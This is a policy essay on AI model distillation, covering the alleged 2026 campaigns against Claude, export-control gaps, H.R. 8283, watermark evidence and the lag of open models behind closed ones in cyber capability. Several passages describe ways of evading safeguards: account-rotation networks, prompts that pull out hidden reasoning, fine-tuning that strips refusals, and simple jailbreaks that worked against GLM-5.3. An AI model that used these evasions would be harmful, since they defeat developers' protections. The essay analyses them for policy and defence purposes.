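Suppose a company wants its model to be better at repairing software. It writes several thousand programming tasks, or has a model write them, and sends them over an API to a stronger model, called the teacher. It saves the answers, along with any reasoning the teacher shows, and throws out answers that fail a check, such as code that doesn't run. It then trains its own model, the student, to predict each remaining answer one token at a time.

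For an answer of T tokens, training reduces the quantity

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where x is the question, yₜ is the teacher's token at position t, and p is the probability the student gives to that token. A token that the student considered 10% likely adds about 2.3 to the sum, while one it considered 50% likely adds only about 0.7. As L falls, the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written.

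Hinton, Vinyals and Dean popularised the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They trained the student on the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible answer. These probabilities contain more information than a single answer, but a customer using an API usually sees only the text.

The teacher can also act as a grader. The student writes several answers to a question, the teacher scores them, and training makes the student more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. In this case the student may never train on any text the teacher wrote.

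Distillation doesn't give the student's developer the teacher's weights or architecture. The student also won't learn facts and skills that the questions don't cover, so the developer has to know in advance which ones it wants.

### What a few examples convey

A student model that is already capable may need very few examples. In *s1: Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues collected 59,000 questions with reasoning and answers from a Google Gemini model, and selected 1,000 of them for difficulty, quality and variety. They fine-tuned an open Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on these 1,000, which took 26 minutes on 16 advanced chips. The model's score on the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 8 to 15, and to 17 when the researchers made it reason for longer. Training on all 59,000 examples gave a score of 16, but training on 1,000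 chosen at random gave only 11.

The Qwen model's own training had already included a great deal of mathematics. The 1,000 examples probably taught it to reason at length and check its work, and added little new mathematics. Weaker student models benefit less. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that models with up to 3 billion parameters did not consistently improve when trained on the long reasoning of much larger ones.

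A student model learns more from a larger set of examples. DeepSeek (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that it trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own reasoning model. The student solved 72.6% of the same competition's problems on average, against 79.8% for the teacher. When DeepSeek trained a model of that size by trial and error, without the teacher's answers, it reached only 47%. This is good evidence that distillation saves a developer work, at least in subjects like mathematics where a program can check the answers. It doesn't show that the student matches its teacher at everything.

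Safeguards transfer less reliably than capabilities. Filters that block dangerous requests usually run outside the model, so the student doesn't get them. The student can learn to refuse if its training examples include refusals, but a distiller has good reason to remove them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls it unlikely that illicitly distilled models will keep the original safeguards, but gives no measurements.

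Other researchers have measured part of the effect. In 2023 Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca, a set of ordinary questions with answers from an OpenAI model. The model then fully answered 16.1% of harmful test requests, up from 0.3%, although nobody had tried to make it less safe. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise found that models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were less safe than the safety-trained models they started from. In both cases the student lost refusals it already had, which isn't quite the same as failing to inherit the teacher's. A developer can also train the student to refuse after distillation.

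A teacher model's refusals don't fully prevent its abilities from being copied either. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that training an open model on a well-protected model's answers could make it better at hazardous tasks, though the open model remained well below an unrestricted frontier model.

### The campaigns of 2026

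On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and uncontroversial answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Agents, programming, data analysis and computer vision |
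| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Agents for programming and the use of software tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. According to the company, the laboratories bought access from resellers that spread requests over large networks of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. In some requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces training examples even when a provider hides the original reasoning.

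Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and other data attached to the requests. Some of that data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. During its campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. If Anthropic's description is accurate, this is strong evidence of who sent the requests and why, but it doesn't measure how much the student models improved.

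In February, OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, The Next Web reported. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable to build Kimi K3. Anthropic reported more large distillation campaigns in October. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) says the company responded partly by stopping users from altering earlier parts of a conversation, because such edits can draw out the model's reasoning.

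The broadest official accusation came in September from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu) to the three companies Anthropic named. The agencies believe the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. They describe systems that switch routes when a provider blocks one, and that test whether a provider has altered its answers to spoil them for training.

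China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. It said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened to retaliate if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry is right that the practice is widespread, and Anthropic calls it legitimate when developers distill their own models, but this doesn't answer the charge about false accounts.

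### How much of China's progress this explains

The three agencies called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The public evidence doesn't settle whether that is true. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, written in the spring by a supporter of sanctions, conceded that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any one laboratory. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, credits DeepSeek-R1 mainly to DeepSeek's own advances in training by trial and error, and expects that ending illicit distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

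The volume of data is a poor guide to how much capability was copied. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of a training set of 15 trillion. But developers use far fewer examples in the last stages of training, when a model learns to reason and use tools. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were far fewer than MiniMax's 13 million, but still 150 times the number of examples needed to train s1.

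The timing also weakens the accusation about Kimi K3. The public could use Fable 5 for only three days in June and then again from 1 July, and Moonshot released K3 in July. Fable's answers could have helped with the final stages of K3's training, but could hardly have helped with the first long run.

Events in November gave some support to both sides. Z.AI missed its planned release date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved, according to a person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). In the same week Z.AI released another model built on an existing one, with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design made it as good as models three or four times its size. Distillation seems to matter a great deal to at least one laboratory's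 schedule, but that laboratory can also make progress in other ways.

### Why export controls miss it

A control on weights or source code doesn't apply to distillation, however much ability the student model gains, because the teacher's weights and code never leave its servers. Under ECCN 4E091, the teacher's training compute could count towards the student's total, but BIS has removed that entry.

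The answers might themselves be "technology" under the EAR, which requires that information be "necessary" to develop an item. The item would be the student model, and its developer certainly uses the answers to develop it. It is harder to show that the answers are necessary, because the developer could replace almost any one of them with text from a person or another model. The whole collection is more likely to qualify, but the provider sends it piece by piece to what look like thousands of separate customers.

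Even if the collection qualified, it would probably be EAR99 unless its content related to a listed item, so a provider could send it to most Chinese companies without a licence. But Zhipu is on the Entity List, so an American company that knowingly sold it a set of model answers might need a licence.

Export controls also put the duty to comply on the sender, which in these cases is the victim. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that an exporter knew about the violation. If it decided that the answers were controlled technology, Anthropic could be liable for millions of unlicensed exports to accounts it was trying to block. The company would have a strong incentive to check its customers, but the laboratory that deceived it might face no penalty.

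American private law offers providers some help. An answer that a provider shows to customers isn't secret, but a court may treat a mass of such answers differently. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), an appeal court held that scraping millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be theft of a trade secret, even though anyone could look up a single quote. Anthropic could make a similar argument, though it would struggle to collect damages from a company in Beijing.

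### H.R. 8283 and the "model extraction attack"

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), known as H.R. 8283, on 15 April. It would restrict an act rather than an item. A "model extraction attack" is the unauthorised extraction of a closed American model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another model, by querying that does any one of the following:

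- gets around the owner's access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
- uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
- breaks terms of use that specifically prohibit training another model on the outputs

Officials may infer the purpose of the queries from their volume, timing and coordination, or from how closely the queries follow another model's development. Training that complies with the owner's terms never counts as an attack.

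The government would assess which foreign entities had carried out such attacks and publish their names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". The president could freeze their assets under the sanctions statute. A committee of agencies would also vote on whether to add attackers to the Entity List, though as drafted that vote covers only attacks after the first assessment. The campaigns of early 2026 would therefore not trigger a vote, but BIS could list the laboratories behind them under its existing powers.

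Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, objects that the definition relies too heavily on terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies, change often and may forbid harmless conduct. Suppose a university in Toronto repeats the s1 experiment with a paid account in its own name, using a model whose terms prohibit such training. The university would meet the third test even though it had deceived nobody. It would also become an "entity of concern", because that term covers any foreign person who carries out an attack, wherever they are. An American start-up could run the same experiment without facing the bill's sanctions.

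Supporters can reply that the owner's permission separates an ordinary sale from theft, and that the owner gives or withholds that permission in the contract. Just Security defends optional sanctions because they give the government room to bargain. Optional sanctions would also let the president ignore the university. In *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to affect very few additional people and entities.

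The reply reasonably predicts how officials would behave, but it leaves private companies to decide which conduct is eligible for federal sanctions. Maldonado would instead require both intentional account fraud and systematic extraction. That would cover everything Anthropic described in February but miss a foreign laboratory that bought access honestly and then broke the terms, which seems an acceptable omission. Deleting the third test wouldn't be enough, because the first one includes "contractual" access controls.

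Either version protects the owner's control over a model rather than the public from a dangerous ability. Under both, a laboratory that uses false accounts to extract only better spreadsheet skills commits an attack, while a foreign company that distils the model's hacking skills under a licence from the owner does not.

FDD Action (2026) supports the bill, arguing that distillation lets China get around chip controls. Anthropic adds that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips too, so the two kinds of restriction reinforce each other. That is probably true for a model with trillions of parameters, but the s1 researchers needed only the equivalent of about seven hours of computing on a single chip.

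### The bill's status and memorandum NSTM-4

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April. In June Huizenga proposed attaching it to a larger bill and putting the Commerce Department, rather than the State Department, in charge of the assessment and the public list (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). Neither chamber appears to have passed it since. Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it on 15 November (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). The bill will lapse in early January unless it becomes law. A separate bipartisan bill, reported in October, would have the government write guidance on stopping distillation attacks (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

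The day after the committee's vote, the White House issued a memorandum, NSTM-4. In it, Kratsios told the heads of federal agencies that the government would share information about the campaigns with American AI companies, help them coordinate, develop defensive practices with them, and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), Kratsios accepted that the copies do not fully reproduce the originals but warned that they perform comparably on selected benchmarks at a lower cost.

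The memorandum creates no offence or penalty. The IAPS policy paper *AI Distillation Attacks* called for specific accountability measures and attention to the laboratories' access to chips. Even the promised coordination has run into difficulty. Just Security explains that companies have withheld details of attacks because they worry that cooperation between competitors could breach antitrust law.

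Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July. Zhou found that by mid-October the government had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation, and it does not appear to have done so since. It listed Zhipu in January 2025, before the accusations.

### New York's distillation clause

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act regulates the developers of large models rather than exports. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 treats some distilled models as "frontier models". It defines distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". The smaller model qualifies if its training cost more than $5 million in computing and the larger model's training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing.

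Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it to follow California's law on frontier models, which has no distillation clause. The amendments rewrote much of the Act and may have removed its distillation clause. The clause is still a useful example of how a law could cover the copy itself.

Under the 2025 wording, it doesn't matter whether the student's developer had permission. This makes more sense than the test in H.R. 8283 if the concern is what the student can do. But the clause would have affected few distillers, because the Act's main duties applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million on training frontier models. The clause also required the teacher to be larger than the student. Outsiders can rarely check the size of a closed model, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, may well be larger than some of the models Moonshot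 allegedly copied. The clause also excluded models distilled from a distilled model, because the teacher had to qualify by its own training.

The two definitions give different results in the same cases:

| What happens | Attack under H.R. 8283? | Frontier model under the 2025 RAISE text? |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese laboratory queries Claude through false accounts | Yes | Only if both models meet the tests of size and cost |
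| The Toronto university trains on answers it paid for, against the terms | Yes | No, the training is too cheap |
| An American company spends $10 million on distilling its own largest model | No | Yes, if the larger model meets the tests |

### Proving descent

Under H.R. 8283, an attack is complete once someone has extracted answers for the forbidden purpose. The provider's records may be enough to show that, and officials would not have to prove that any model was distilled from another. A law that covers the student model, as the New York clause did, requires evidence of how that model was trained.

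A student model that introduces itself as Claude is weak evidence of distillation, because the web is full of text written by chatbots. A watermark provides stronger evidence. At each step, the provider uses a secret key to divide the possible next tokens into two halves and slightly favours one. A student trained on enough of this text picks up the same slight preference. In 10,000 tokens from an unrelated model, about 5,000 should fall in the favoured halves, with a standard deviation of about 50. A count of 5,250 would be five standard deviations too high. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) reports detecting such traces with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

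Fedasiuk quotes Bessent, who said in July that the government was finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. If he meant statistical marks of this kind, the government could support its case by publishing the test. A distiller can weaken a watermark by having another model rephrase the answers, and a provider cannot add one to answers it has already sold. A watermark would also not show who asked the questions, since a laboratory could have obtained the text from someone else.

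### Answers bought from someone else

A laboratory can obtain the teacher's answers without querying it. It can buy a set of questions and answers from a vendor. It can also hire contractors to write expert answers and get text they copied from Claude instead. The House Homeland Security Committee found in its joint investigation that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models.

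H.R. 8283 covers only part of this trade. It applies to foreign companies that knowingly provide accounts to laboratories the model's owner has barred, and its public list would include anyone who "directed" an attack. A laboratory that commissions a vendor to query Claude would therefore qualify for the list. One that buys an existing dataset probably wouldn't, because it has neither made nor directed any queries. The vendor might have carried out an attack, but an American vendor is not an entity of concern.

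Congress could borrow the rule from trade-secret law that makes a buyer liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that the seller had obtained the secret improperly. Laboratories would then have to ask vendors where their data came from. It would still be hard to prove what a buyer in Shanghai had reason to know, and a vendor may have mixed answers from several models with text written by people.

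Copied abilities become even harder to trace when a laboratory publishes its distilled model. Just Security cites an analysis that found that abilities taken by a few Chinese laboratories were spreading to others through open releases and published methods. A company in Brazil can download Kimi K3 and train a smaller model on its answers without opening an account with anyone. Even if some of K3's abilities came from Claude, the Brazilian company would not have carried out an attack under H.R. 8283, because K3 is neither closed nor American.

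## What can still be controlled once a dangerous capability spreads

A government that keeps the best model's weights from spreading gains time until somebody publishes an equally capable model. In 2026 that took two to seven months, depending on the skill and how researchers measured it. Some of this delay would exist without the law, because companies guard their weights for commercial reasons. Distillation probably shortens the delay.

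### How far open models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored at least as well on a general index of capability and the day the open model's developer published its weights. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind on 1 December.

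The gap widens after a release because the open model's score stays the same while time passes. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. An average over several months is therefore longer than a gap measured on release day. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by a research group that tracks AI progress, gives an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

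Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The comparison also depends on the choice of tests. On benchmarks compiled by the research firm SemiAnalysis, the open model DeepSeek V3 almost matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, scoring 94.1 points to its 95.5. But OpenAI had already released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length, so open models were catching up on older tests while the leaders moved ahead in a new skill.

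Several groups have measured hacking skills separately. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks, some easy enough for a data analyst and others needing a decade of security experience. It also had models attack simulated company networks, one of which requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks. On the networks, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and because a model may stall for lack of long-term planning rather than hacking skill.

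| Measured by | Skill | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found open models closer to the leaders in hacking than in general ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reports that Epoch AI's researchers found the opposite. The two groups tested different models, and the leading models improved unevenly. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had recorded, while the open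 model GLM-5.2 had only matched their predecessors.

There is less evidence on biology, and it is older. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other skills from its cyber results. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned the company's open model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible. The tuned model still did worse on biological tasks than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had released four months earlier, and only slightly better than existing open models. This suggests that open models were more than four months behind closed ones on biological tasks in August 2025, but it is weak evidence about late 2026.

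### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and called it the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. The company gave access only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. These defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic.

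Open models were well behind the leading American models that summer. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and records how far a model gets towards a working attack. According to CAISI, Kimi K3 scored 32%, more than any earlier open model. The Decoder reported that the leading American models averaged 76.2%.

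In mid-August Zhipu announced GLM-5.3. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws in real software, slightly above the 83.8% of Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Its ExploitBench score of 54.4% was far above Kimi K3's but well below the American average, although the testers may have used different settings. GLM-5.3 had apparently caught up at triggering flaws but not at turning them into complete attacks.

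Zhipu withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. It then published them under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison, but the finding fits AISI's experience with other open models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, AISI's testers simply asked again a few times.

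How long Anthropic's restriction kept the ability out of general reach depends on whose measurement is right. The House Homeland Security Committee relied on Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 builds complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, and concluded that Americans can no longer assume a safe six-month lead in cyber. If that finding is right, the restriction worked for less than five months. Lee and Barry's result is less alarming. Their index puts open models six or seven months behind, which at GLM-5.3's launch meant the level of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. By that measure, open models had still not caught up with Mythos Preview.

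### Filtering the training data

A developer can weaken a dangerous skill before release by leaving the relevant material out of training. Moonshot removed cyberattack data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced on 23 October, according to a Reuters report summarised by InternetUA. It took the data out of both the training text and the environments where the model practises by trial and error. The company said it did not want to publish weights that would raise the absolute limit of hacking ability.

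Moonshot measured the effect with its own test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. It probably removed so little because writing an attack is mostly programming, and Moonshot wanted to keep the model's general programming skills. By Moonshot's own measure, it met its aim, because an open model with a higher score already existed. But an attacker can still download a model that solves about four tasks in five.

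Filtering has worked better on biological knowledge. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Filtering increased the computing required by less than 1% and did not noticeably harm the models' general abilities. Further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material did not fully restore the knowledge. But the models could use dangerous information when someone put it in the question, so filtering gives little protection against a user who already has the relevant papers. The researchers also tested fairly small models, and mainly measured what the models knew rather than what they could help someone do.

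No law appears to have required Moonshot to filter its data. A law that did would define the type of training material it covers, as the proposed limits on pathogen data do. This would be harder for hacking than for virology, because a course on secure programming has to explain attacks, and the public history of almost any large program shows where its flaws were.

### Limiting computing power

Chip controls apply to hardware, which nobody can copy by downloading. About 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Fortune (2026) reported that Yutong Zhang, president of the Chinese developer Moonshot, said the company could not simply use more computing power and had to concentrate on research and efficiency. The shortage therefore seems to constrain Chinese developers,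 although Moonshot still came within 64 days of a leading closed model.

Computing limits are much weaker against someone who only wants to run a published model. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which at one byte each take up 320 gigabytes and fit on a single server with eight H100 chips. The November 2026 rule on remote access applies only above about 750 H100s. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated attacks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A chip shortage can limit how many attacks a group runs at once, or slow the training of the next model, but it won't stop a criminal from running a published model on a rented server.

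### Screening DNA orders

A person who gets a virus design from a model still has to make the virus, and usually orders the DNA from a company. Many suppliers compare orders with the genes of known pathogens and check the customer. Because they screen the DNA sequence itself, it doesn't matter whether the customer used a closed model, an open one or a textbook. A 2024 American framework used the term "sequence of concern" for the DNA that screening should flag. It required scientists with federal research funding to buy from suppliers that screened, but did not require every supplier to screen. In May 2025, the White House ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.

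The screening has gaps. Edison, Toner and Esvelt reported in 2024 that they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. AI can also redesign a dangerous protein so that its gene no longer resembles the original. Wittmann and colleagues tested this at Microsoft with 72 proteins in a 2025 study in *Science*. After software makers updated their screening tools, the tools caught on average 97% of the designs most likely to work. Suppliers could therefore adapt without knowing which model an attacker had used. But the updated tools still missed a few designs, and they help only if suppliers screen their orders.

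### Punishing misuse and repairing software

Criminal law prohibits acts, such as entering a computer without permission, so it usually doesn't need to define AI. Some laws also cover tools. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime requires its members to punish people who make or supply a program "designed or adapted primarily" for such crimes, if they intend it for that use, and protects authorised security testing. A general-purpose model would rarely meet that definition, for much the same reason that it falls outside the export entries for intrusion software. A version fine-tuned to write ransomware and sold to criminals would probably meet it.

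Criminal laws work when the police can reach the offender. In October 2024 a Tokyo court gave a suspended prison sentence to a 25-year-old man with no technical background who had used chatbots to write malicious software. Many ransomware groups operate from countries that do not extradite them, so criminal penalties are a weak deterrent for those groups.

Repairing software protects people even from attackers whom the police never find, and Project Glasswing used the months before GLM-5.3 to do this. After someone finds a flaw, programmers still have to fix it and users have to install the fix. Firefox's developers publish many fixes in the browser's open source code before the update reaches users. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026), Ament, Edelman and colleagues had GLM-5.3 study such fixes and work out what they repaired. It built working attacks on six Firefox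 releases for about $1,000 each. A victim only had to visit a web page for the attacker to copy files from the victim's computer. A delay between publishing a fix and getting the update to users can therefore help an attacker who has an open model.

A law can speed up repairs by placing duties on software makers. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 applies to "products with digital elements", from browsers to baby monitors. It requires manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities, and to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting one. The duty to warn was due to start in September 2026 and the duty to fix in December 2027. At the current pace, open models will probably match today's leading models well before the duty to fix begins.

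### Is the delay worth its cost?

AISI treats the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. The best evidence for that view is Glasswing's 10,000 vulnerabilities, which show that defenders can use a few months productively. That figure doesn't show how many of the flaws programmers fixed before GLM-5.3 came out, or how many attacks the fixes prevented. A few months would help much less against a biological weapon.

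Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April. He thought attacks would have increased, but as a faster version of an existing trend, and pointed out that little had visibly changed more than a month after Zhipu published GLM-5.3. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October" followed later that month. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it and no longer sure "fine" was the right word. The wave is hard to interpret, since defenders who search harder also disclose more flaws.

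People who think controls mainly burden lawful users can point to defenders who rely on open models. Zhipu and its partners used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, according to ChinaTechNews. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Critics of controls can also point to the June 2026 order on Fable 5, which cut off American customers along with foreigners. Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit, replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware group can. Both may be right, since a software company with its own security team can start using a new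 model much faster than a hospital can.

Others argue that only rules that apply at or before release can work, since a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model once its weights are public. The bypass rates for GLM-5.3 and the low cost of running it support this argument. Such a rule would restrict release, perhaps until an independent laboratory had tested the weights for specified abilities, and could also cover filtering.

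Jurisdiction makes open models difficult to control. The EU AI Act requires evaluation of open models with systemic risk only when a developer puts them on the EU market. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing new models reportedly leaves out open ones, and China's draft catalogue would give open releases automatic licences. The strongest open models come from Beijing, where Zhipu waited two weeks by choice and Moonshot decided for itself what to filter.
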